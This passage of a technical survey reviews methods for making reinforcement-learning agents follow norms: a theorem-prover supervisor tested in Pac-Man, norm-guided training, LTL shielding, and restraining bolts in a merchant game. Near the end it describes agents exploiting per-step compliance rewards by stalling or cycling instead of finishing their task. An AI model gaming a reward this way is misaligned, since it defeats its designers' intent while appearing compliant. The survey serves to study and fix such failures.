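The score can also go wrong when an action brings new norms into force. Suppose two norms apply at the start. An action that breaks one and fulfils the other scores 1 − 1 = 0. An action that breaks both, but triggers three secondary duties and fulfils them, scores 3 − 2 = 1, so it ranks higher. A plain count of violations would avoid this. None of these problems can show up in Pac-Man when the only norm is a ban on eating ghosts.

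### Six tests of 100 games

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor with two policies. The algorithm behind the "safe" policy doesn't distinguish scared ghosts from ordinary ones, so the agent learns to avoid them all. With the "hungry" policy, the agent learns to eat scared ghosts. A "vegan" set of norms forbids eating any ghost, and a "vegetarian" set forbids eating only the blue one.

| Policy | Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
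|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | none | 88% | 1,189.4 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| Hungry | none | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
| Safe | vegan | 89% | 1,193.39 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Hungry | vegan | 92% | 1,211.67 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Hungry | vegetarian | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 / 0.79 |
| Hungry | vegetarian, plus "danger" | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 / 0.88 |

The hungry policy is the real test of the supervisor, because its training rewarded the behaviour that the norm forbids. Under the vegan norms it ate no ghosts, and its average score fell by about 292 points. It had been eating an average of 1.7 ghosts a game, worth 340 points, while winning five more games in 100 under the norms added about 50 points a game. Together these changes account for nearly all of the fall, so the supervisor did not otherwise make the agent play worse. With only 100 games per test, though, differences of a few percentage points in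 games won mean little.

With the safe policy, the supervised agent and Noothigattu and colleagues' agent both ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game, and the supervised agent scored slightly less. Since compliance was the same, the supervisor's advantages here are its written norms and its log.

### Violation reports and the "danger" norm

Whenever no compliant action is available, the supervisor saves a report with the state of the game. The reports showed Pac-Man caught between two scared ghosts, or in a corner with a ghost blocking the only way out.

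The vegetarian Pac-Man agent can also eat a blue ghost without breaking any norm that applies when it chooses its move. This happens when both reach a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost isn't yet scared when the agent chooses, so nothing forbids the move, but the game then makes the ghost scared before working out who eats whom.

Neufeld and colleagues identified four places in the maze where the agent might be unable to comply. They added the norm `⇒O ¬enter_danger` and rules under which moving towards one of these places when a ghost is nearby counts as entering danger. With this norm in force, the vegetarian agent ate no blue ghosts, and its policy did not need retraining.

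This shows how a person can use the reports to improve the norms, but it is weak evidence that the new norm worked, because the agent had eaten only one blue ghost in the 100 games without it (0.01 per game).

### What 1,000 games showed

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues repeated the tests in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), training the agent for 250 games instead of 100 and running 1,000 games per test. All the results below are for the hungry policy.

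| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| vegan | 90.7% | 1,209.86 | 0.023 / 0.02 |
| vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
| vegetarian, plus "danger" | 90.1% | 1,361.06 | 0.00 / 0.81 |
| vegan, "cautious" | 13.9% | 28.36 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| vegan, "over-cautious" | 0% | −174.95 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

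The vegan agent ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, or about four per 100, so the perfect result of 2021 was due to either luck or the different training. The vegetarian agent ate no blue ghosts with or without the danger norm, apparently because it was better trained and stayed out of the risky places anyway.

The journal version also offers a proof that the agent runs out of compliant actions only in the two situations from the reports, when it is between two ghosts or when a ghost blocks the only exit. The proof relies on the claim that two ghosts can't block three directions. But a ghost diagonally next to Pac-Man is one step from two of the cells Pac-Man could enter, and on the cautious reading this rules out moving to either. In an open part of a maze, one ghost to the north-east and another to the west could therefore rule out north, east, west and standing still. The logs support the weaker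 claim that nearly all the violations happened between two ghosts.

The "cautious" norms forbid entering the cells with power pellets, so that the ghosts never become scared. Pac-Man can still win without these pellets but rarely did, for two reasons. It let ordinary ghosts catch it when eating a power pellet would have saved it. The policy also doesn't take the supervisor into account, so it keeps choosing a direction that the supervisor removes, and if its next-best choice is to stop, Pac-Man may stand still until a ghost arrives. The "over-cautious" norms make winning impossible by closing off whole regions that contain food, and the agent obeyed them and lost every game.

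#### Exceptions and repairs

Two further tests added permissions that depend on past violations. In the first, an agent that had eaten a ghost was permitted to eat any others for the rest of the game. In the second, it was permitted to eat only the ghost of the same colour. To make this possible, the supervisor stored each violation as a fact that remained true until the game ended. In 1,000 games, the agent in the first test committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts, and the agent in the second committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts.

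Neufeld and colleagues think that the rewards for eating permitted ghosts affected what the agent learned and led it into more situations where a first violation was unavoidable. This is plausible, and it would be a serious flaw in any system that lets an agent receive rewards for violations during training. But the ordinary vegan agent had eaten 43 ghosts, and the difference between that and 55 could easily be chance.

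In the journal version, the researchers also tried a contrary-to-duty obligation: if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They took a situation from one of the violation reports, with a scared ghost on either side of Pac-Man. Moving east or west now broke two norms and stopping broke only one, so the supervisor recommended stopping. To get this result, they had to reverse the counts-as link, so that a duty to go north leads to a duty to eat the ghost. The same constitutive norm thus needed one encoding for the ban and another for the contrary-to-duty rule. They show the new rule working in this situation but report no batch of games with it.

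### Penalties from the prover's verdicts

A supervisor that steps in at the last moment can't teach an agent to plan around the norms. In 2022, Neufeld therefore used the same prover during training, a method called norm-guided reinforcement learning. The agent has two objectives, the game's points and a norm objective with the reward

R_N(s, a) = −1 if SPINdle proves O(¬a) in state s, and 0 otherwise.

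The designer no longer has to decide which combinations of state and action to punish, because the prover derives them from the norms. The agent either combines the two objectives in a weighted sum or ranks them lexicographically.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are best on the norm objective. Changing the penalty from −1 to −10 multiplies every value on that objective by ten, so their order stays the same. The penalty's size therefore does not matter under the lexicographic order. In a weighted sum, multiplying the penalty by ten has the same effect as multiplying the weight by ten, so the designer still has to find a large enough weight.

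The first tests used a maze of only 5 by 3 cells with one ghost, because the agent stored its Q-values in a table. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent, and eating the ghost counted as not being benevolent. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000.

| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
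| Norm-guided | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Points only | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0.0 |
| Norm-guided | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The weighted sum and the lexicographic order gave identical results, so the table shows them together. The supervisor alone prevented all violations but made the agent play much worse. With norm-guided training alone, the agent won more often but still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. With both, it had the highest score and ate only one ghost, in the collision at a power pellet described earlier.

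The supervisor can prevent a violation only when the agent has a compliant alternative. It removed all but one of the 142 violations, so nearly all of them must have been avoidable when they happened. The mathematical results apply to a policy based on the true Q-values, but an agent's estimates can still be wrong in some states after 9,000 games.

Neufeld then added a permission to eat the ghost and retrained the agent. Its results exactly matched those of the agent trained only for points, as they should, since the permission removes every penalty.

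#### The larger maze

For the larger maze, Neufeld replaced the table with an estimate based on a few features of the game, such as how many ghosts are one step away. After 300 training games, the norm-guided agent ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games without the supervisor and 21 with it. An agent that trained only for points ate 43 with the supervisor. Neufeld concludes that norm-guided training did better than the supervisor alone, but the difference between 34 and 43 is too small to be sure of that. All the agents won about 91% of their games.

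The lexicographic order failed in this maze. Pac-Man never moved from its starting position, where it had no chance of eating a ghost. Under a strict ranking, no number of points can justify even a tiny risk of violation, and when values are estimated, moving may always seem slightly riskier than staying put.

A permission to eat blue ghosts caused a different problem. The norm-guided agent kept avoiding them because its features counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour. Once Neufeld gave each colour its own feature, the agent ate an average of 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. An agent can learn a distinction in the norms only if its features represent it, and here a person had to notice and fix the problem.

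### Counting violations

Norm-guided training also failed on contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld (2024) demonstrates this in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, using a version of the travelling merchant in which a merchant under attack must negotiate and unloading counts as negotiating. The trained agent avoided the dangerous area it could get around, but fought the bandits in the one it couldn't. Fighting and unloading both received a penalty of −1, and fighting let the agent keep its goods.

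The supervisor's method of detecting violations had another flaw. Suppose that singing, like unloading, counts as negotiating. If we write both links as regulative rules, as in Pac-Man, a duty to negotiate produces a duty to unload and a duty to sing. The merchant can take only one action at a time, so the program includes rules that make each action exclude all the others. Each duty then forbids what the other requires, even though either action would fulfill the original duty to negotiate.

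Neufeld's solution is to test each action by adding it to the facts. The constitutive norms can then run in their natural direction, from unloading to negotiating and from singing to negotiating. A violation occurs when SPINdle proves that something is obligatory and can't prove that it is the case:

viol(s, a) = { ¬p : +∂O p and −∂C p }.

A merchant who is attacked in a dangerous area commits two violations by fighting (being in danger and failing to negotiate), but only one by unloading or singing.

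The agent now chooses its action in three stages. It first keeps the actions with the highest value on the norm objective, then narrows these to the ones with the fewest immediate violations, and finally picks the one that earns the most. Fighting and unloading have the same long-term value on the norm objective, so the second stage decides between them. The retrained merchant unloaded in the unavoidable dangerous area and stayed out of the other, which is the right behaviour on the sub-ideal reading.

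Neufeld also tested a map with four dangerous areas. The merchant could either enter the second area or avoid it and then have to pass through two more. It entered, breaking a norm once instead of twice. The supervisor alone would have kept it out, since a compliant move was available at that point.

This kind of planning depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, violations four and eight steps ahead count as 0.66 and 0.43, which add up to slightly more than one violation now. If they are eight and twelve steps ahead, they add up to only 0.71, so the agent would stay out of the second area and commit two violations later.

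Neufeld writes that the policy minimises the expected total number of violations, with later ones discounted. Strictly, it minimises the number of steps with at least one violation, because the penalty is −1 however many norms an action breaks. Discounting aside, the agent would prefer a route with one step that breaks five norms to one with two steps that break one norm each. The count of violations matters only when actions tie on the norm objective. Exact ties are likely in the merchant's game, which has little randomness, but learned values would rarely be equal in a game with more chance events. A penalty proportional to the number of violations would avoid both problems, although it would still treat all norms as equally serious. Neufeld mentions weighted violations as future work.

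### The cost of running a prover

In the large maze, the theory rarely had more than 50 rules, and SPINdle processed it in 1.1 milliseconds on average. Finding a lesser evil took about 46 milliseconds. That is fast enough for Pac-Man, but training an agent may take millions of steps, and the prover has to run at each one.

Many of those runs repeat earlier ones, because the verdict depends only on the action and the labels that appear in the norms. In 2024, Neufeld therefore calculated all the verdicts in advance and stored them in a table called a normative filter. In the merchant's game, only two labels appear in the norms, danger and attack, so the table covers four combinations of labels for each action. Building the table took 484 milliseconds, and using it cut training time by about 99.5%.

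The saving depends on the norms mentioning few labels. Twenty labels have more than a million combinations. The Pac-Man norms refer to positions, and three characters can occupy 220 cells in over ten million ways, without counting which ghosts are scared. Leaving out impossible combinations helps, but the designer has to know which ones they are.

### Filtering compared with training

Filtering an agent's actions and training it on penalties have nearly opposite strengths. Filtering lacks foresight, which Neufeld illustrates with a self-driving car whose planned route leads to a private road. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance, and the car has to turn round. If the road leading there is one-way, the car must either enter private property or reverse illegally. A car trained on penalties could have chosen another route at the start.

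Filtering gives a better guarantee than norm-guided training. Whenever a compliant action exists, the agent takes one, however badly it has been trained. The guarantee covers only what SPINdle can derive from the present facts, so it doesn't cover the accident at the power pellet. Filtering also doesn't keep the agent out of situations where every action is a violation. Norm-guided training has proofs about the best possible policy, but the 142 ghosts show how far a trained agent can be from that policy.

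A filter also makes norms much easier to revise. To turn the vegan agent into a vegetarian one, the researchers deleted the rule about orange ghosts and kept the policy. When they gave the supervised agent in the large maze permission to eat blue ghosts, it ate an average of 0.831 of them a game and no orange ones, and the change required no new features. A norm-guided agent has to train again after every change. AIhub reports the same drawback for normative restraining bolts, Neufeld and colleagues' later method of penalising violations.

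Training also loses the explanations that SPINdle's log provides during play. Neufeld proposes running the supervisor again to produce a report only when the agent chooses an action that violates at least one norm. The report would show which norms the action broke, but not why the agent had learned to prefer it.

The experiments support using both methods together, at least where running the prover during play is practical or the filter table is small enough. Neither method handles norms about time well. The prover evaluates one state at a time, and although the supervisor can store a past violation as a fact, it has no general way to represent a duty with a deadline.

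## Temporal logic constraints and what they lose, 2015–2022

Deadlines are easy to express in linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole path, the sequence of states a program or agent passes through, so it can express what must happen before, after or until something else. In the 2010s researchers began to use LTL formulas to keep learning agents safe, and some wanted to use them for norms as well.

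### Always, eventually, until and release

LTL adds temporal operators to propositional logic, including □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"). The same symbols mean "necessarily" and "possibly" in other modal logics.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Xφ | φ holds in the next state |
| □φ | φ holds now and in every later state |
| ◇φ | φ holds now or in some later state |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at some point, and φ holds in every state before that |
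| φ R ψ (release) | ψ holds up to and including the first state where φ holds, or for ever if φ never holds |

The formula □(attack → X¬attack) means that no attack lasts longer than one step. Release (R) is the dual of until (U), and φ R ψ is short for ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ).

Paths in standard LTL are infinite, but a merchant's journey ends, so Neufeld and colleagues use the finite-trace version, LTLf, in their 2024 paper. In LTLf, "every later state" covers states only up to the last one. Xφ is false in the last state whatever φ is, because there is no next state. ◇φ is false if the path ends before φ happens, whereas on an infinite path there is always time left for φ to happen.

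### Shielding

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, add a separate program, called a shield, that blocks any action by the agent that could lead to a breach of an LTL formula. The formula has to be a safety specification, which means that every path that breaches it does so at some definite point, after which nothing can undo the breach. "The tank never holds less than one litre" is a safety specification, and so is "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The formula ◇at_market isn't one, because at any point on an infinite path a merchant could still arrive later.

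The designer supplies the formula and a model of the environment. The model can leave out most details, but it must allow for everything the real environment might do. A program treats the problem as a game in which the environment and the agent take turns, and the agent wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The program computes the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does, and the shield blocks every action that might take the agent out of that set. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the shield intervenes while the car can still stop.

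The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the action the agent chooses and replace it only if it is unsafe. The first arrangement resembles the normative supervisor, but the supervisor checks only the next action. A shield with a model of the roads could keep Neufeld's self-driving car out of the one-way street that leads to private property.

The case for shielding is strong because the guarantee holds during training as well as afterwards and doesn't depend on how well the agent has learned, although it does depend on the model being right. The tools have also become much easier to use. With the software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one command turns a simulated environment into a formal model, so the user doesn't have to write the model or even look at it. In one example, an agent has to reach a goal on slippery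 ground without falling into lava. The software calculates the shield once, before training, from the lowest probability of ever entering the lava, and the user can vary the threshold.

### The privacy paradox

Governatori (2014) argues in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* that temporal logic may be unsuitable for norms. A norm can be violated without contradiction, but the obvious translation of "p is obligatory" as □p makes a violation contradictory. For example, "the merchant ought not to be in danger, and it is" becomes □¬at_danger ∧ at_danger, which cannot be true.

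His main example is a fictional Privacy Act with three sections, based on Australian law:

- Nobody may collect personal information unless a court order authorises it.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose an organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the illegal collection of personal information. But the organisation never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was also illegal, and nothing excuses that. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and they all agreed.

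He translates prohibitions with □ and permissions with ◇, since a permission is the absence of a prohibition and ◇A is equivalent to ¬□¬A. If A stands for collecting personal information and D for collecting medical information, part of the third section becomes □¬A → □¬D. The organisation did collect personal information, so □¬A is false and the conditional is true regardless of D. The other formulas are also true, so the organisation appears to have complied with the Act.

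Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation, because "A is permitted" doesn't mean "A will eventually happen". They describe the paths that break the Act instead. If C stands for a court order and B for the destruction of the personal information, these are the paths where

◇(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬◇B))).

That is, at some point without a court order, the organisation either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys. A second formula describes the fully compliant paths, and a third describes those that comply only because the organisation destroyed what it had collected. Every path satisfies exactly one of the three, and the organisation's path satisfies the first, as it should. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, the Act would also need a time limit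 for the destruction. A shield would need one too, because ◇B alone is not a safety specification.

Governatori had anticipated this reply. He granted that his argument defeats only one formalisation, but he thought it was useless to describe the compliant paths, because people would first have to work out which paths those were. This fairly describes what Alechina and colleagues did, but it is not an objection if a program can identify the compliant paths.

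### Describing compliance

In 2022 Neufeld and colleagues offered a proof that no LTL formula can represent an obligation. Suppose a formula for O(p|q) were true on exactly the paths that comply with the obligation, and take any such path. The formula's negation should mean that p is not obligatory when q holds, which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so the path complies with it too, and the negation must also be true on that path, which is a contradiction.

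The proof assumes that truth must match compliance for permissions as well as for obligations. Without that assumption, □(q → p) would qualify, because it is true of exactly the paths that comply with O(p|q). But its negation, ◇(q ∧ ¬p), means someone breaks the norm, not that the norm doesn't exist. So a formula can describe compliance but can't express that something ought to be so.

Neufeld and colleagues call □(q → p) a compliance specification. Their 2024 paper gives a specification for each of three types of obligation, using β for the trigger and δ for the deadline.

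| Type of obligation | Compliance specification | When the agent complies |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | □(β → α) | α holds in every state where β holds |
| Maintenance | □(β → δ R α) | after β, α holds up to and including the state where δ first holds |
| Achievement | □(β → α R ¬δ) | after β, α holds at least once before δ does, or δ never holds |

The merchant has an achievement obligation if, starting from home, it must visit the market before sunset:

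□(at_home → at_market R ¬sundown).

Release requires ¬sundown to still hold when the merchant arrives, so arriving in the same step as sunset is too late. On a finite trace, a merchant whose journey ends before sunset has complied even if it never reached the market. To rule this out, a designer has to add another requirement.

A duty to pay an invoice within seven days is also an achievement obligation, □(invoice → pay R ¬day_8). A customer who hasn't paid an invoice received this morning has not yet violated the duty, because the formula becomes false only if day 8 arrives without payment. This formulation avoids the problem that compensation chains have with deadlines.

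### How the merchant's second norm disappears

The merchant's two pacifist norms are both punctual, so the natural way to combine them is

□¬at_danger ∧ □((at_danger ∧ attack) → unload).

If the first part is true, the merchant is never in danger, so the condition in the second part is never met and the second part is automatically true. The whole formula is therefore equivalent to □¬at_danger, which no longer expresses the duty to unload.

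Once the merchant enters a dangerous cell, the formula is false of its path whatever it does next. An agent trained to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula then has no reason to unload, since that probability stays at zero. It also has no reason to follow any other norm joined to the formula by "and", such as reaching the market before sunset.

One can instead require weak compliance, which allows an agent to breach a norm only if it obeys the matching contrary-to-duty obligation. Neufeld and colleagues prove that in simple cases this makes the primary norm redundant, so deleting the ban on danger would not change which paths are weakly compliant. Weak compliance suits the Privacy Act, where destroying the information makes up for collecting it. It is absurd for Forrester's gentle murder, because it would allow any number of murders as long as they were gentle.

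Neither version captures the sub-ideal reading, on which the merchant should avoid danger but should unload if it does enter danger. This reading needs at least three classes of paths: those that avoid danger, those where the merchant enters danger and unloads, and those where it enters danger and keeps its goods. A single formula sorts paths into only two classes. Alechina and colleagues' three formulas produce three, but a shield enforces a single specification and does not rank the paths that violate it.

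### From a rulebook to a formula

The 2022 paper also answers Governatori's complaint about who does the reasoning. Its algorithm takes a set of norms in defeasible deontic logic and produces a compliance specification:

1. It lists every possible combination of labels.
2. For each combination, it runs SPINdle with those labels as the facts.
3. If SPINdle's conclusions include a violation, it marks the combination as bad.
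4. It writes a formula requiring the agent never to enter a state with a bad combination of labels.

Neufeld illustrates this with a rule that electricity should be saved when a room is empty, where having the lights off counts as saving electricity. The labels "on" and "empty" give four combinations. Only having the lights on in an empty room violates the rule, so the resulting formula is □¬(on ∧ empty).

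SPINdle handles constitutive norms, exceptions and priorities before anyone writes a formula, so in principle they cause no difficulty. But the resulting formula contains nothing about saving electricity, so a reader can't tell what the rule is for. Changing a norm also requires running the algorithm again and rebuilding the shield.

The number of combinations doubles with each label. The merchant game has 29 labels, most of them for what is in the merchant's cell and the four neighbouring cells, so there are over 500 million combinations. In practice the algorithm can skip labels that the norms don't depend on, and it only has to run once, before training.

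The published formula is also flawed because it describes a bad combination of labels only by those that are true. Suppose again that merchants with an armed escort are permitted to be in danger. Then at_danger alone is a bad combination, but at_danger with escort is fine. The formula for the bad combination is □¬at_danger, which also forbids escorted merchants from being in danger. Neufeld and colleagues' proof that the formula matches the norms exactly overlooks such cases. An easy repair is to include the false labels too, which gives □¬(at_danger ∧ ¬escort).

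#### Norms about actions

Labels describe states, so the algorithm needs a second stage for norms about actions. Without it, every state with a red light would count as bad, because the driver ought to stop and stopping is not a label. The designer describes each action by the labels before and after it. For example, extracting wood becomes at_tree ∧ X at_wood, since a felled tree leaves wood in the merchant's cell. The algorithm then adds each action to the facts in turn and runs SPINdle again. An action that fulfils all the obligations in a bad state becomes mandatory there, and one that breaks a norm in an otherwise good state becomes forbidden there.

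This works only if each description fits just one action and covers all of that action's outcomes. Suppose a merchant stands by a tree and wood already lies in the next cell. Walking into that cell also fits at_tree ∧ X at_wood, so a ban on felling trees would stop the merchant from walking there. Neufeld gives the example of a driver who ought to sound the horn when an oncoming car swerves into their lane. If "sounding the horn" is described as the other car swerving now and not swerving in the next state, the description leaves out cases where the other driver ignores the horn and wrongly includes cases where the other driver corrects course unprompted.

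Another weakness of the second stage is that, as published, it requires the first listed action that would fulfil a duty, even when others would also fulfil it. If unloading and paying a toll both count as negotiating and unloading is listed first, a merchant that pays the toll obeys the norm but violates the formula.

### The merchant tests

Neufeld and colleagues tried the algorithm on the merchant with two normative systems, and compared the results with the supervisor's. The first requires the merchant to be environmentally friendly. Deforestation counts as unfriendly, and picking up wood counts as deforestation, but a merchant with no wood is permitted to pick some up. The resulting formula is

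□((at_wood ∧ has_wood) → ¬(at_wood ∧ X at_collected)),

where at_collected is the label of a cell from which the merchant has just picked something up. In a stricter variant, cutting down a tree also counts as deforestation, and a merchant that may pick up wood may also extract it. One permission thus leads to another, as in the Privacy Act. The second system contains the pacifist norms, in the version with a duty to negotiate.

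| Norms | Best path that obeys the formula | Path under the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Environmentally friendly | fells trees for the reward but picks up wood only once | the same |
| Environmentally friendly, stricter variant | takes wood from only one tree | the same |
| Pacifist, full compliance | never leaves the area around its home | unloads in the first dangerous area and avoids the second |
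| Pacifist, weak compliance | goes through both dangerous areas | as above |

The formulas handle exceptions, constitutive norms and linked permissions, which temporal logic was expected to handle badly, but they fail on the contrary-to-duty obligation. Every route to the market starts through a dangerous area, so the merchant stays at home if full compliance is required, and weak compliance gives it no reason to take the safe route later.

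The weak formula has a further problem. It is equivalent to

□(at_danger → (¬empty ∧ X empty)),

where "empty" means that the merchant is carrying nothing. The formula thus requires a merchant in danger to be carrying goods and then to have none in the next state. A merchant that arrives empty-handed breaks it, although it has nothing to give the bandits.

These tests are weaker evidence than the Pac-Man experiments. Tempest, the shielding tool that the researchers wanted to use, was still under development, so they picked by hand the best paths that obeyed the formulas, and no agent trained under a shield. The result for the pacifist norms follows from the logic, so this hardly affects it, but the tests don't show how well an agent would learn under the formulas.

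### Giving each norm a weight

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, avoid part of the problem by writing each norm as a separate LTL formula with its own weight, instead of joining the norms with "and". A program turns each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the labels of each state and tracks whether the agent is obeying the norm. When two norms conflict, the agent can suspend one, for a penalty that depends on that norm's weight. The agent looks for the behaviour with the lowest total penalty, so it still has guidance when it can't obey every norm. It can also recover when bad luck forces a breach. Kasenberg and Scheutz report reasonable behaviour in all four test scenarios, which involve a vacuum-cleaning robot.

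Neufeld objects that the method would not accommodate contrary-to-duty obligations, and the 2024 paper notes that Kasenberg and Scheutz don't mention them. The objection seems too strong, at least for the merchant. If the penalty is 1 for being in danger and 3 for keeping its goods during an attack, a merchant that has to pass the bandits incurs a penalty of 1 if it unloads and 4 if it fights, so it unloads. It also has a reason to avoid the next dangerous area, unless the detour would break other norms. The duty to unload remains because the two norms are separate, and it would disappear only if they were combined into one formula.

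The method also requires someone to choose the weights, and it does not include permissions or constitutive norms. The agent must know in advance how likely each action is to lead to each state, which Q-learning does not require.

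## Penalties for violations: restraining bolts, 2024–2025

Kasenberg and Scheutz's agent needs a model of its world before it can weigh one norm against another. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that also attaches a number to each formula but works with ordinary Q-learning. The name comes from the device that droid owners in *Star Wars* use to limit what their droids do. A restraining bolt here is a list of LTLf formulas, each with a reward that the agent earns when the formula is true. In 2024 Neufeld and colleagues reversed this, so that the agent loses reward when it breaks a norm.

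### How the original bolt works

Q-learning uses only the current state, so the bolt keeps track of each formula with an automaton, as Kasenberg and Scheutz do. The automaton has a few states of its own, and it is in one of its "final" states exactly when the path so far makes the formula true.

In one of De Giacomo and colleagues' examples, a robot has to serve every guest at a party exactly one drink and one snack. The automaton for a single guest needs five states: nothing served, drink only, snack only, both (the only final state), and a failure state for a second drink or a second snack.

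The agent then learns over pairs of states instead of single ones. With automata for n formulas, its state is (q₁, …, qₙ, s), where s is its ordinary state and qᵢ is the state of the i-th automaton. Its reward is

R′ = R + the sum of rᵢ over all automata that have just moved into, or stayed in, a final state.

If the robot has 100 ordinary states and the automaton has five, the table of Q-values covers up to 500 states. Each combined state includes the part of the past that affects the reward, so the robot can behave differently before and after serving the drink.

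The bolt and the agent can have separate sensors. At the party, the robot perceives positions and objects, while the bolt also tracks each guest's identity, age and what they have received. The robot receives from the bolt only the state of the automaton and the reward. The same bolt can therefore work with different agents. De Giacomo and colleagues fitted one bolt to two versions of the arcade game Breakout, one where the agent could only move its paddle and one where it could also shoot. Both agents learned to clear the bricks column by column from left to right.

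De Giacomo and colleagues' proof that the agent loses nothing by not seeing the bolt's features assumes that these features don't help predict the next step once the agent's own state and the states of the automata are known. This assumption doesn't always hold. If the bolt forbids serving alcohol to minors and guests of random ages arrive at the bar, a robot that can't perceive age will never learn whom to refuse. In the party test, the guests sat in fixed places, so location was enough to identify each guest.

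The experiments show that the method can work, but not how reliably. De Giacomo and colleagues chose the training times so that the agent would always find a policy that satisfied the formulas. They give no general guarantee that an agent will satisfy the formulas, during training or afterwards, and they do not specify how large the rewards should be.

### Why paying for compliance fails

Most norms are conditional, and a conditional is true whenever its condition is false. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. A car that earns a reward whenever the rule is satisfied also earns it on an empty road. It may learn to put off arriving, because every extra minute on the road brings more reward.

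Neufeld and colleagues work this out on a tiny map. The merchant starts in a dangerous cell and passes a rock and a tree on its way to the market. It earns 50 for extracting a resource and 100 for each one it delivers. The bolt pays r at every step where □(at_tree → ¬extract) is true, so the merchant should leave the tree alone. They compare three policies, with discount factor γ:

- Obey: fight free, take the ore, leave the tree and go to market. The value is 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).
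- Break the norm: do the same but take the wood too. The value is 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴.
- Stall: stay with the bandits and keep trying to flee, which never works, until the damage ends the game after 15 attempts and costs 50. The value is r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

Obeying the norm is better than breaking it if rγ⁴ is greater than 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰. Dividing by γ⁴ gives r > 50 + 100γ⁶, so r must be greater than about 103.14 when γ is 0.9.

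Obeying is better than stalling if

50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵ > r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴).

The left side is 40.50 + 34.87 + 10.29 = 85.66, and the bracket on the right is 1.428, so r must be below 59.99. No reward is both above 103.14 and below 59.99. A different discount factor might help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the merchant's main task.

The first bound seems too high for the original bolt, though, because the sum for breaking the norm subtracts the reward for only one step. Once the merchant has felled the tree, "always" is false for the rest of the path, so the merchant should lose the reward for all six remaining steps. The bound then falls to 103.14 ÷ 4.686 = 22.01, and any reward between 22.01 and 59.99 seems to work.

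However, the merchant can also stall for a few rounds, then fight free and obey. If V is the value of obeying at once, one round of delay is worth r + γV, which is more than V when r > (1 − γ)V. Since V is 75.37 + 6.513r, delay is better whenever r is above 21.61. The reward must be above 22.01 to protect the tree but at most 21.61 to prevent delay. No reward meets both conditions, so the conclusion of Neufeld and colleagues still holds, though narrowly. If felling the tree earned 40 instead of 50, a reward of 21 would both protect the tree and prevent delay.

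The example shows how rewards for compliance can pull an agent away from its task, though it doesn't prove that such rewards always fail. In the researchers' experiments, agents got stuck in cycles collecting these rewards.

De Giacomo and colleagues' tests couldn't reveal this problem, because each episode ended as soon as the agent satisfied a formula. Their framework also includes a label for the end of an episode, so a designer can reward compliance once, at the end. That removes the reason to stall, but the reward is then all or nothing. An agent that has felled one tree has lost the reward and has no further incentive to spare the rest.

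### From compliance to violation

Neufeld and colleagues keep the automata but penalize violations instead of rewarding compliance. They negate each compliance specification to get a violation specification, and attach a penalty to it. For a punctual obligation, the violation specification ¬□(β → α) is equivalent to ◇(β ∧ ¬α), which means that at some point β holds and α doesn't. A normative restraining bolt is a set of violation specifications with their penalties.

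| Norm | Specification | When it becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual obligation O(α\|β) | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) | β holds without α |
| Maintenance obligation, deadline δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | after β, α fails no later than the first state where δ holds |
| Achievement obligation, deadline δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | after β, δ arrives before α has happened |
| Permission P(α\|β₁ ∧ β₂), as an exception to F(α\|β₁) | ◇(α ∧ β₁ ∧ β₂) | the agent uses the permission |

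The idea comes from Anderson's reduction, with a number in place of his sanction s. On the tiny map, obeying is now worth 75.37 and breaking the norm is worth 143.04 − 0.6561r, where r is the penalty. Stalling is worth −10.29, because it no longer earns anything. Obeying is therefore worth the most for any penalty above 103.14, with no upper limit.

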